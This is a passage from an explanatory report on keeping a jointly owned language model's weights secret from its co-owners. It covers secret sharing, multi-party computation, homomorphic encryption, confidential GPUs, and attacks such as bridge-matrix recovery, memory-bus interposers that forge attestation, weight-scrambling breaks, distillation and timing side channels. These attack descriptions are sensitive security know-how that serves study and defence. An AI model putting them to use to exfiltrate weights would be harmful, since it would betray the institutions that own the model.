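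An attacker may not need a record if it has held the same stage twice. In the 2×2 example, suppose it held the later stage at moments 0 and 2, so it has [2 0; 1 1] and [2 0; −1 −1]. Multiplying the first matrix by the inverse of the second gives the bridge matrix, [1 0; 0 −1], even though the attacker never saw T₁. The paper's equations imply that the same calculation works in a transformer. The matrix Q in each normalisation layer changes only when a transform changes, so an attacker with two copies of Q can compute the bridge between them, even during training.

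Long and colleagues analyse an attacker that holds neighbouring stages at different times, but not one that returns to a stage it has held before. Such an attacker would need to hold each pair of neighbouring stages close together in time, but not all 16 stages within three time steps, because its repeated copies of each stage would connect the pairs. Partial incompatibility has the same requirement, and the paper gives its approximate probability as ((T − 2)(3pR)²)^(S−1). With p = 0.01, R = 10, S = 16 and a million steps, success is practically certain. If this reasoning holds, the estimate of 0.4 per cent is far too low. Restricting each participant to one stage permanently would prevent this attack, but only if the network could recognise people who rejoin under false names.

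The paper does examine an attack that uses activations. If the same text passes through the model at two moments, the activations at a boundary differ only by the bridge matrix, X′ = XB. Once the attacker has enough linearly independent rows (2,048 for Llama 3.2 1B), it can solve for B exactly. Long and colleagues acknowledge that this attack would bring the excludability ratio close to zero. They consider it impractical because the network sends different texts to randomly chosen machines, and they propose statistical checks to catch anyone who feeds in false activations.

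However, a participant who is also a customer can choose the text. A finished model processes the same question the same way at both moments, and a few thousand tokens could supply enough rows. The attacker would need its questions to pass through machines it controlled both times, which random routing makes less likely on any one attempt. But the attacker can easily ask again, and the statistical checks wouldn't help because the activations are genuine.

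### Parties that hold every stage at once

Transforms don't protect against a coalition that holds all the stages at the same moment, because its pieces already fit together. Long and colleagues assume that no attacker controls more than a small fraction of the machines. That may be reasonable for a large network of strangers, but A to D together hold the whole model. If all four colluded, or if only C's block were missing, changing the weights every 30 seconds would make no difference. The transforms could still help the partnership against an outside thief who stole A's layers in January and B's in March, provided the thief couldn't calculate how to convert one set to match the other.

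The company that coordinates an open network may also be able to collect every layer. In Avraham and colleagues' run, Pluralis's own machines averaged the weights within each stage and saved the checkpoints that newcomers downloaded. Pluralis therefore had access to every stage, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights. Contributors had to trust Pluralis not to combine the stages.

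Checkpoints also conflict with deleting the transforms. If every machine that holds a particular stage fails, an old checkpoint of that stage won't fit the rest of the model unless somebody has kept the transforms made since it was saved. The network could instead checkpoint all the stages at the same moment, but anyone who stored those checkpoints together would have a working copy of the model.

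Avraham and colleagues present UPMs as an extension to their system. Their run used AdamW, so it can't have used the transforms as published. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* lists another public run, of a 13-billion-parameter model in September 2026. It also lists four papers that the system is based on, and the UPM paper is not one of them.

The UPM paper passed peer review for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but all eight authors work at Pluralis Research. The company's founder writes in *A Third Path* that he set it up to develop Protocol Learning, so the company has a commercial interest in the method. No independent team appears to have published a replication or an attack.

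Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method also prevents outsiders, including people who want to check whether the model is safe, from inspecting or disabling the weights. They suggest that participants jointly monitor the model's behaviour and enforce usage policies. Monitoring can detect harmful answers, but it can't replace examining the weights.

The transforms don't change the model's answers, so they don't prevent distillation. In Protocol Learning the contributors earn their income by selling access, so they can't prevent distillation by refusing to answer queries.

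## What do secret sharing and encrypted computation guarantee?

Model splitting only ensures that copying the model takes a lot of work. With secret sharing, if too few parties combine their pieces, they can't recover anything about the model, however much work they do.

### Why too few shares carry no information

In the additive scheme described earlier, a program picks A's, B's and C's shares of a weight at random and sets D's so that the four shares add up to the weight. To anyone without D's share, every value of the weight is equally likely.

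*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a scheme in which any k of n shares are enough to recover a secret. It works because k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1, just as two points determine a straight line and three a parabola. A program picks a random polynomial whose value at x = 0 is the secret, then gives each party a different point on it, excluding the one at x = 0. The arithmetic wraps around at a prime number, so if the prime is 101, then 101 counts as 0 and 102 as 1.

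Suppose the weight is 7, k is 3 and the random polynomial is 7 + 20x + 3x². A receives its value at 1, which is 30. B, C and D receive its values at 2, 3 and 4, which are 59, 94 and 135, and the 135 wraps round to 34. A, B and C can recover the weight as 3 × 30 − 3 × 59 + 94 = 7. A and B alone cannot, because for every possible weight from 0 to 100 there is exactly one parabola through their two points. For example, they cannot rule out a weight of 50, because it would fit their shares if C's share were 36.

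Three parties that are one secret share short have only random numbers, so they would have to train from scratch, and the hardness of model completion is 1. If the shares were real layers instead, three parties holding three-quarters of them could start retraining from there. Secret sharing takes more storage, because every party needs a share of every weight. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a system for adapting language models under secret sharing, uses 64 bits per share, four times the 16 bits in which operators often store a weight. With 64-bit shares, institution A would store four times the size of the whole 16-bit model instead of a quarter of it.

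Shamir also noted that the parties can change their shares without changing the secret, by switching to a new polynomial with the same value at zero. Shares from different polynomials can't be combined to recover the secret. Long and colleagues' transforms aim at the same effect, but with Shamir's shares there is no bridge matrix to calculate, because a single old share reveals nothing about the new ones. As with the transforms, nobody can check that the parties delete their old shares.

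### Multiplying numbers that nobody can see

To add two shared numbers, each party adds its own shares and sends nothing. Multiplying a shared number by a public one also requires no communication. Multiplying two shared numbers, such as a weight and an input, is harder because the result includes A's share of the weight times B's share of the input, which neither party can calculate alone.

The usual solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses a prepared triple of random numbers a, b and c, with c = ab. The parties hold the triple as shares and don't know its values. In the example below, A and B multiply a weight w = 7 by an input x = 3, again wrapping round at 101.

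| Number | A's share | B's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 60 | 48 | 7 |
| Input x | 90 | 14 | 3 |
| a | 33 | 73 | 5 |
| b | 20 | 89 | 8 |
| c | 77 | 64 | 40 |
| w − a, opened to both | 27 | 76 | 2 |
| x − b, opened to both | 70 | 26 | −5 |
| Product | 43 | 79 | 21 |

A and B tell each other their shares of the two differences, so both learn that w − a = 2 and x − b = −5. They use the identity wx = c + (w − a)b + (x − b)a + (w − a)(x − b), which gives 40 + 16 − 25 − 10 = 21. Each party computes the first three terms on its own shares, and A adds the last one. The product stays split into shares, so the parties can use it in the next operation.

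Opening the difference 2 reveals nothing about w, because a is random and unknown. This holds only if the parties use each triple once. If they used the same a with a second weight of 12, the opened difference would be 7, and they would learn that the two weights differ by 5. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) forbids reusing random masks in its system for the same reason.

Someone also has to prepare the triples. A dealer who prepares them knows that a is 5, and can work out the weight after seeing the opened 2. Xie and colleagues assume that the dealer colludes with neither party. Partners who don't trust a dealer must generate the triples jointly, which takes more computation and traffic. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026) describes the triples as the main communication bottleneck even when there is a dealer.

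### What the guarantee covers

Cryptographers define the security of multi-party computation (MPC) by comparing a real protocol with an imaginary one, in which a fully trusted outsider collects everyone's inputs, does the calculation in private and gives each party the output it is entitled to. The real protocol is secure if any group of parties, up to the size the protocol is designed to withstand, learns nothing from the run beyond its own inputs and agreed output.

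To prove this, researchers write a program called a simulator, which receives only the coalition's inputs and outputs and produces a fake record of the run. If nobody can tell the fake record from a real one, the real one reveals nothing beyond those inputs and outputs. Xie and colleagues' proof takes this form and lists what their system reveals openly, including the training settings and the length of each text. For a shared model, the partners would normally know the architecture too.

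Protocols differ in how many colluding parties they can withstand. Honest-majority protocols assume that fewer than half of the parties collude, which means at most one of four institutions. This stronger assumption lets them guarantee that the others get their answer even if a cheating party drops out, but it also means that no single institution can veto the model's use. Dishonest-majority protocols can withstand three colluders out of four, and any institution can stop a run. They can't guarantee fairness, because a party may receive its answer and quit before the others get theirs. Shamir warned that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group. If all four institutions' shares are needed, the model is also lost when any one of them loses its shares.

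Once a coalition reaches the threshold, it can recover every weight by combining its shares with simple arithmetic. This takes almost no effort, and the other partners might not notice, since the colluders only exchange files they already hold. Suppose A, B and D turn against C. In a split model, they would still have to replace C's block. With shares that require all four parties, they would have nothing, but with a threshold of three, they would have the whole model. In *PUMA* (2023), a system for running language models among three computers, any two of them can reconstruct the weights. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) reports tests with 11 to 63 parties.

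### Parties that cheat during the calculation

Many protocols are secure only against semi-honest parties, which follow the instructions but try to learn what they can from the messages. A malicious party may send anything. *Muse* describes an attack on protocols that assume a semi-honest client. The attack let a malicious client learn the server's weights with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that used only the model's answers.

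Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025), in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*, dispute one argument for the weaker protocols, that companies won't risk being caught. In almost all such protocols, a cheating party can add an error of its choice to the result of a multiplication, even though it can't see the numbers. The researchers used these errors to corrupt models and reconstruct training examples, with essentially no risk of detection. They tested the attacks in an ordinary simulation of training, not in a running MPC system, but the protocols permit the errors they used.

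Protocols for malicious parties can attach a secret-shared tag to each number, calculated with a key that no party knows. In arithmetic modulo 101, if the key is 9, the weight 7 has the tag 63. A party that secretly raises the weight to 8 must also raise the tag to 72, and without the key it has one chance in 101 of guessing the right change. Real systems use far larger primes and several tags. In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), this kind of check detected an altered share and stopped the run in under a millisecond on a local network. The check prevents the cheating party from learning anything from the altered result, but doesn't remove that party from the partnership.

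### Encrypted weights and jointly held keys

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers. For example, it can multiply encryptions of 7 and 3 to get an encryption of 21 without exposing any of the three numbers. Martic and colleagues pointed out that an untrusted machine could train an encrypted model while several parties hold shares of the decryption key. To release an answer, each party would apply its key share to the encrypted answer, and combining the results would reveal only that answer, without anyone assembling the key.

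Most encrypted transformers use a scheme called CKKS, which packs many numbers into one ciphertext (an encrypted message) and calculates on all of them at once, with small errors. Each multiplication uses up some of the ciphertext's capacity for further multiplications. An operation called bootstrapping restores the capacity, but *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) notes that it is slow and adds more error.

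Too few secret shares reveal nothing, even to someone with unlimited computing power, whereas encryption relies on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The machine's operator has a full set of encrypted weights and could keep it until enough key holders agree to collude. The key holders also have to know what they are decrypting, because the operator could submit an encrypted weight in place of an answer, and helping to decrypt it would reveal the weight.

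Most published systems hide the user's input from the operator, who still has the whole model. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) distinguishes between encrypting the weights and encrypting the user's input. In *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025), the server applies readable weights to encrypted text, as it does in *MOAI* (2026) and in *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Encrypting the weights too would turn each product of a weight and an activation into a product of two ciphertexts, which takes more computation.

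The parties can also use a jointly held key in a much simpler way, by combining their key shares, decrypting the weights and running the model normally. Forethought's proposal for nine founding members works this way. Shamir described the same idea for signing company cheques. A device reads three executives' cards, rebuilds the signature key, signs the cheque and destroys the key, so the key exists only for a moment. But a language model that serves customers has to stay in memory for as long as the service runs, and anyone who can read that memory can copy the model. Once the parties have consented to one use, whoever controls the machine can keep using the model without asking them again. Calculating on shares avoids this because the weights never exist in one place, and the parties have to cooperate again for each new word.

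### What it costs to run a model this way

In 2018, Martic and colleagues cited overheads per multiplication of more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times for MPC, and ruled out both for training large networks. These figures are a poor guide to the overhead for a transformer, though, because most of it comes from other operations. When Xie and colleagues profiled a training step built from standard MPC operations, matrix products accounted for only 9 per cent of the traffic, partly because most of the weights in their setting are public. Nearly all the rest came from functions such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions. These functions need comparisons and exponentials, which take many rounds of messages between the parties.

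| System | Task | Time | Who can read the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PUMA* | LLaMA-7B produces one token | About 5 minutes | Any two of the three parties |
| *MOAI* | BERT processes up to 128 tokens on a GPU | 2.36 minutes, averaged over 256 texts | The operator |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B reads a 128-token prompt on eight GPUs | 21.6 seconds | The operator |
| Xie and colleagues | A small addition to RoBERTa-large trains for 150 steps | 2.5 hours on a local network | Everyone for the base model, one party for the addition |

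At *PUMA*'s speed, an answer of 500 tokens would take about 42 hours. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports that BumbleBee, a later system, takes about eight minutes per token to run the same model on ordinary processors. It also reports traffic of about 285 gigabytes for Iron, an early system for transformers, and about 60 gigabytes for its successor, BOLT. It puts the slowdown from running a model in an enclave at under 7 per cent, which explains the appeal of sealed hardware as a faster substitute.

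Published slowdown factors vary widely because their baselines do. *EncFormer* (2026), which combines homomorphic encryption with MPC, reports a factor of roughly 30,000 for BERT-base, a small language model. Its baseline is 4.5 milliseconds on a fast GPU, so the secure version takes a little over two minutes. *SecureRouter* (2026) reports that the same model takes under a second without MPC and can take more than 60 seconds with it. Both results mean waiting a minute or more for a model far less capable than modern ones.

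Homomorphic encryption is getting faster. On one GPU, You et al. ran BERT-base in 24.6 seconds, down from the 602 seconds reported for an earlier system. Their time of 21.6 seconds for Llama 3 covers only reading the prompt, not generating a response, and the weights are readable throughout. It is therefore a poor guide to how long the model would take to run if co-owners hid the weights from each other.

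Training is also slower when the servers are far apart. Xie and colleagues ran the same training on two servers over two emulated networks. It took 2.5 hours on a local network of 3 gigabits per second with a delay of 0.8 milliseconds, and 27.7 hours on a long-distance link of 200 megabits per second with a delay of 40 milliseconds. Four institutions in different countries would be closer to the second case. They could pay for a faster link, but the delay is harder to reduce because it depends on how far the signals have to travel.

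### Training a model that no party has ever seen

Secret sharing protects the weights only after someone divides them into shares. If institution A trains the model and then hands out shares, A may have kept a copy. To be sure that no party ever had the whole model, the partners would have to train it under secure multi-party computation (MPC).

Xie and colleagues believe that theirs is the first system to fine-tune a language model with the whole backward pass computed on secret shares. The model, RoBERTa-large, has about 355 million weights, all public. The system trained only an adapter, a set of small extra matrices that adjusts the model to a task. The adapter has about 131,000 numbers, is attached to the last eight of the model's 24 layers, and was trained on 16 examples per category. Training sent 3.9 terabytes per party on short film reviews and 20.5 terabytes per party on long business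 reviews, which took nearly 12 hours.

MPC systems usually store fractions as whole numbers in a fixed range, and an efficient method of rounding them occasionally produces an enormous error. In ordinary use such an error spoils one answer, but in training it stays in the optimizer's memory and distorts every later step. Xie and colleagues' system detects damaged steps by their huge gradients and discards them without revealing which steps they were. It discarded about a tenth of the steps on short texts and half on the longest, but accuracy stayed within 1.7 percentage points of ordinary training.

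Nobody has demonstrated MPC training near the scale of a modern language model. A run on short reviews processed about 80,000 tokens in 2.5 hours, or nine per second. At that rate, processing the two trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 2 would take about 7,000 years. More machines could share the work, but the largest Llama 2 also has roughly 200 times as many weights as RoBERTa-large, and in a jointly owned model all of them would be secret.

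The partners could compromise by training a split model and then secret-sharing the finished weights. Each institution would divide its own layers into shares, distribute them and delete the originals. No institution would have seen more than its own quarter of the model. However, all the weaknesses of model splitting would apply during training, and the partners would have to trust each other to delete the originals.

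### Why a perfect protocol still permits distillation

A secure protocol guarantees only that the real run reveals no more than a trustworthy outsider would if it held the model and answered questions. A customer could still save the outsider's answers and train a student model on them, even though the outsider never leaks a weight. If the permitted answers are enough to train a good student, even the most secure protocol won't prevent it. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* treats the extraction of a model from its answers as a separate problem that needs a separate defence.

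Xie and colleagues show how much permitted outputs can reveal. They examined three earlier systems in which a service provider trains a private adapter on a customer's data. The systems hide the adapter but let the customer see some results of each training step. One reveals activations, and the other two reveal only the model's scores for each category. In the experiment, the customer followed the rules and trained its own adapter to reproduce the results it saw.

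A copy made from the activations for a single batch of 32 film reviews agreed with the original on 99.2 per cent of test reviews. A copy made from scores alone agreed on about 94 per cent, once the customer had added public sentences to its batches as extra questions. Copying added less than the 94 per cent suggests, because a model that the customer trained on its own examples, without the provider's help, agreed with the original on up to 92.2 per cent of cases in the three easier tasks. On the hardest task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the copies reached 83 to 93 per cent, compared with at most 72 per cent for the customer's own model. These findings did not contradict the systems' security proofs, which allow the customer to see the activations and scores.

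An adapter with 131,000 numbers on top of a public model is much easier to copy than a whole language model, so these percentages don't carry over to the model that A to D share. But they do show why it matters what counts as output. Under MPC, the four institutions could reveal each answer only to the customer who asked. B would then no longer see the activations that pass through a split model, so it couldn't record the inputs and outputs that would help it replace a neighbour's block, although it could still ask questions as a customer.

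The partners could agree to release only text and withhold the probabilities, which would make each answer less informative. But the secrecy that protects customers would also prevent A to D from seeing that one of them was asking millions of questions to train a student model, unless they built a counter into the calculation.

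## Can sealed hardware hide the weights from the party running it?

Running a language model on secret shares can take minutes per word. Sealed hardware, an approach the industry calls confidential computing, runs the whole model at nearly normal speed, but its secrecy depends on the chips working as their makers intend. Suppose institution D owns the data centre, and A, B and C want to run the joint model there without letting D copy it.

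### From the encrypted file to the answer

D stores the model as an encrypted file. The partners can divide the key with Shamir's scheme so that decryption requires all four shares. As with secret sharing, whoever prepared the file may have kept a readable copy. The partners can prevent this by also training the model in sealed hardware, with a program that encrypts the weights before they leave the hardware.

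To start the model, D launches a confidential virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. The real processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, and the host's operating system never has the keys. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so those need protection too. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how NVIDIA provides it on what were then its two latest generations of server chips. Each GPU has an identity key fused into the chip and runs only firmware (the chip's built-in software) that NVIDIA has signed.

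A, B and C then ask for attestation. The processor signs a digital fingerprint of the software it loaded, and the GPU signs a report of its own. Certificates link both signatures to the manufacturers. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks the processor together with an NVIDIA H100 or B200 GPU. The partners who accept the result are trusting the processor's maker (Intel or AMD) and NVIDIA to have designed the chips correctly and to keep their signing keys safe.

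The partners also trust the chip makers never to sign an update that leaks data. A signature shows who issued the firmware, but not that it is harmless. The partners could refuse any version they haven't examined, but that could leave known flaws unrepaired. Examining firmware is also difficult. NVIDIA's system, for example, is proprietary, and its official documents mention some technical details only briefly. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) fills in some of these from an inspection of NVIDIA's software. All three chip makers are American. In Forethought's proposed treaty organisation, encryption is supposed to restrain the United States, but the other members would depend on companies that the US government can regulate.

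If the four institutions accept the reports, each encrypts its key share so that only this virtual machine can read it, then sends it in. The program inside combines the shares and decrypts the model in protected memory. Each institution has to check the reports itself, because an institution that ran the check for everybody and held the complete key could release the model alone.

Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. A program that printed all the weights would get an equally valid report. The partners therefore have to read the source code, compile it themselves and compare the result's fingerprint with the attested one. They could also require the program to shut down after a set number of answers, so that D would need all four key shares again to restart it. This would restore some of the repeated consent that MPC provides.

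The weights then have to move from the processor to the GPU. In one method, the processor puts encrypted data in an unprotected area of memory called a bounce buffer, and the GPU copies it and decrypts it in its own protected memory. If both chips support it, they can instead encrypt the connection between them. The customer's question arrives over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine, and the answer returns the same way, so D can't read either. The customer has to check the attestation too, or trust someone who has.

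### Speed on recent chips

Confidential computing adds little overhead because the chips compute on unencrypted data internally and encrypt mainly what passes between them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on one machine with the protection on and off. With it on, a language model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5 per cent slower on four B200 GPUs and about 3 per cent slower on eight. Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13 per cent slower, because training sends more data between GPUs and the protection encrypts all of it.

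Badly configured software made the model 30 to 40 per cent slower. The processor sends the GPU many small instructions, and encrypting the command channel added about 12 microseconds to each. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions per step, each step took 2.4 times as long with the protection on. When the software recorded the sequence once and replayed it as a single instruction, the step took 4 per cent longer than without protection.

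Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, but other measurements are similar. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found losses of 4 to 8 per cent on the older H100, which shrank as the GPU processed more text at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a fairly stable loss, although the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when the protection was on. An operator would therefore need some spare capacity for busy periods.

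These figures cover models that fit on one machine. NVIDIA's support for larger groups of chips is recent. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes (2025) listed eight-GPU operation for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but only single-GPU operation for the B200. Asad and Grunseid tested eight B200s the following year, but did not measure traffic between machines, which they consider harder to handle under confidential computing. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would fill eight such machines, and a large training run needs many more. Asad and Grunseid also did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker.

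### Scrambled weights on an ordinary GPU

Many GPUs have no confidential mode. A cheaper design that doesn't need one puts a small enclave on the CPU and leaves the heavy multiplication to an ordinary GPU, whose memory the host can read. In the simplest version, the enclave keeps a few layers and the GPU gets the rest unchanged. Huang and colleagues attacked this arrangement by retraining the layers hidden in the enclave. Later versions scramble the weights before giving them to the GPU, and the enclave unscrambles the results.

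The scrambling has to be simple. If the enclave multiplied the weights by a large secret matrix, undoing the effect could take about as much work as the multiplication it was trying to avoid. Designers have therefore mostly changed the order of a matrix's columns and multiplied each column by a secret number. In this small example, the enclave swaps two columns and scales them by 5 and 2:

| Matrix | First column | Second column |
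|---|---|---|
| Private weights | (3, 4) | (1, 2) |
| Scrambled weights on the GPU | (5, 10) | (6, 8) |
| Public base model | (3.1, 3.9) | (0.9, 2.1) |

For the input (1, 1), the GPU returns 15 and 14. The enclave divides these by 5 and 2 and swaps them to get the right answer, 7 and 3.

The weakness is that many private models are public ones that their owners have fine-tuned (trained further on their own data), which changes most weights only slightly. Scaling a column changes its length but not its direction, and reordering the columns changes neither, so scrambled columns can be compared with public ones by direction. In the first scrambled column, the second number is twice the first. The corresponding ratios in the public model are about 1.3 for the first column and 2.3 for the second, so the scrambled column probably comes from the second. Two numbers are too few for a reliable match,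 but real columns have hundreds or thousands, and unrelated columns of that length rarely point in similar directions.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes ArrowMatch, a 2025 attack by Wang and colleagues that used this similarity. The attack recovered the hidden order of the columns in five widely used schemes, then used the model's answers to estimate the columns' lengths. Wang and colleagues also proposed a repair, ArrowCloak, which changes each column's direction by adding a different multiple of one secret vector. Against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch did little better than an attacker who could only query the model.

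Wang and colleagues argued that breaking ArrowCloak was as hard as solving learning with errors, a problem that much modern cryptography relies on. To show this, they would have had to prove that any method of breaking ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors. Liu and colleagues point out that Wang's team only rewrote ArrowCloak's equations in a form similar to learning with errors, which doesn't prove how hard ArrowCloak is to break.

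Liu and colleagues then broke it. Every column contains some multiple of the same secret vector, which leaves a pattern across the matrix that an attacker can estimate and remove. In six tests, they matched at least 99.92 per cent of the columns to the public model without querying the private model. The reconstructed text and image classifiers gave the same answer as the originals in 94 to 99.5 per cent of cases, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.6 percentage points.

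Adding more secret vectors weakened the attack but did not stop the column matching. With 512 vectors in BERT-base, the attackers still matched 99.98 per cent of the columns, but their copy agreed with the original only 48 per cent of the time on a task with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing. However, correcting for 512 vectors in a 768-by-768 matrix, the size of many in BERT-base, would take the enclave about a third more multiplications than calculating the product itself.

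Researchers have continued to find attacks on other designs. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) finds weaknesses in designs whose enclaves save time by preparing their random masks in advance. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes the common scrambling methods in one algebraic framework, derives a systematic attack on all of them, and adds two new operations to block it. Given what happened to ArrowCloak, partners shouldn't rely on the new operations until other researchers have tried to break them.

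Liu and colleagues tested small models that their owners had fine-tuned from public ones. If A to D train their model from scratch, no public model will resemble it closely. But D could instead use an earlier version of the joint model, if it saved one during training or the partners published one. How closely that version matched would depend on how much the weights had changed since.

### What the 2025 physical attacks obtained

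A fully sealed model avoids the scrambling problem, but its processor still has to store data in memory modules that the machine's owner can reach. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and the rest of the computer.

*Poster*, a summary of the TEE.fail attack by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, traces the weakness to Intel's switch to deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same location always encrypts to the same value. An observer can therefore learn which encrypted values stand for which contents, and use this to work out a secret key. Intel made the switch to protect up to a terabyte of memory on servers. Its earlier enclave technology for personal computers, SGX, could protect up to 512 megabytes. The server version also lost its protection against someone who alters memory or replays old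 contents.

| Attack | Memory type | Technologies affected | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | About $1,000 | An attestation key in under 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $50 | Reading and changing protected memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer standard | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from Intel machines and signing keys from an AMD one |

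The costs of WireTap and Battering RAM come from The Hacker News (2025). Earlier work had put the price of an interposer setup at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts, with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and D would have both.

Theft of an attestation key matters most for a shared model. An attacker who has the key can sign a report stating that any computer is a genuine enclave running the approved program. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data in enclaves. The network then sent them the secret on which its encryption depends, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. If D did the same, A, B and C would check the report, find nothing wrong and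 send their key shares to an unprotected machine. D would then have the whole model for about $1,000 in equipment, which gives an excludability ratio close to zero.

Chuang and colleagues ran programs on GPUs without any protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation check by presenting a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They didn't have to break the GPU, because the forged Intel report hid that the processor and GPU were not in the same protected machine. They took the key from an Intel processor that had all current security updates.

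Repairing attestation alone would not be enough. Chuang and colleagues also took a private key directly from one of Secret Network's enclaves, without a forged report, and it gave them the network's master key. They did not try to steal a model. But D already stores the encrypted model file, so if it could obtain the short key that decrypts the file, it would not have to read billions of weights from memory.

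### How the makers replied

Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM fall outside the scope of its memory encryption, and that it would not register them as vulnerabilities in the public CVE catalogue. It recommended an optional integrity mode on newer Xeon processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory, but not against attacks like WireTap, which only observe it. When TEE.fail extended WireTap to newer processors, Intel maintained its position in its response, *TEE.fail* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors through a software update, so a real fix would have to wait for new chips.

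AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its response to the Battering RAM researchers, says the company plans no fix because the attack is outside its published threat model, the list of attacks a product is meant to withstand. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same about TEE.fail. AMD did issue fixes for another attack that needed physical access, which exploited a firmware flaw and could have let an attacker run its own code on AMD's security processor. AMD can update firmware, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes these fixes as an extra layer of defence.

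These replies fit how the makers designed the products. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that chip makers gave up resistance to physical attacks in exchange for very low overhead. Cloud companies are supposed to provide that protection by guarding their buildings. A customer who rents a confidential machine therefore trusts both the chip maker and the cloud company.

### When the host is the adversary

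Chip makers rely on the operator for physical security, so their guarantees don't cover a physical attack by D, which is what worries A, B and C. A remote intruder has to break into D's systems, avoid its security staff and find a software flaw. Even an intruder who takes over the operating system can't read the enclave's memory through it. But D can open the server whenever it likes, buy identical machines to practise on, choose when to install updates and keep trying for years. Its own staff are also the people who would normally report a break-in.

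D may not have to touch the machine that runs the joint model, because Chuang and colleagues were able to use a key from one processor to sign forged reports for any other computer. The partners can limit this by accepting reports only from a list of specific processors, which Chuang and colleagues recommend for machines in physically secure locations. This would stop D from using a key stolen from another server, but not from attacking a server on the list.

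Other proposals add evidence about where a machine is and who controls it. Intel suggests that platform owners identify which Intel certificates belong to their machines, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations vouch for machines to reduce the risk of physical attacks. Such a statement would be worthless coming from D, so the partners would need either a neutral company to host the machine or guards and inspectors from all four institutions at D's site. Either way, keeping the weights secret would depend on people watching the building as well as on the chips.

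The partners could also limit what a successful attack exposes by combining sealed hardware with model splitting. Each institution would host an enclave containing eight of the 32 layers, encrypted under a separate key. If D broke into its own enclave, it would get only the eight layers it would hold in an ordinary split model. But activations would have to travel between the four sites for each word the model generates.

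## What do timing, power use and memory traffic reveal?

Even if institution D never gets past the encryption around the joint model, it can measure side channels such as its machines' running time and power use. Researchers have recovered model architectures from such measurements many times and individual weights a few times. No published experiment appears to have recovered a complete trained model of realistic size from real hardware.

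### How running time gives away a layer's width

A larger layer takes longer because it needs more multiplications, and it has more weights to fetch from memory. The chip reads and writes memory in an order that follows the order of the layers. Power use varies with the values being processed, because a chip uses energy when its stored bits switch between 0 and 1.

The time a matrix multiplication takes can reveal a model's width, which is the number of activations per token. Many transformer layers multiply each token's activations by a square matrix with that many rows and columns. Suppose a processor does a trillion multiplications per second and takes 16.8 milliseconds on this step for a text of 1,000 tokens. It has done 16.8 billion multiplications, or 16.8 million per token. The width is the square root of that, about 4,100. A timing error of up to 2 per cent puts the width off by up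 to 1 per cent. Designers usually choose multiples of a number such as 128, which chips handle efficiently, so the width is probably 4,096, the only multiple of 128 in that range.

The layer then multiplies its 4,096 activations by a wider matrix, which takes 67.1 milliseconds. Dividing 67.1 million multiplications per token by 4,096 gives a width of about 16,400. This time, five multiples of 128 lie within 2 per cent of the estimate, so the copier can't yet tell which of them is the width.

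Real timings are harder to interpret because chips process matrices in fixed-size blocks, so several widths can take the same time, and because other programs running on the same machine can affect the timings.

### Recovering the architecture

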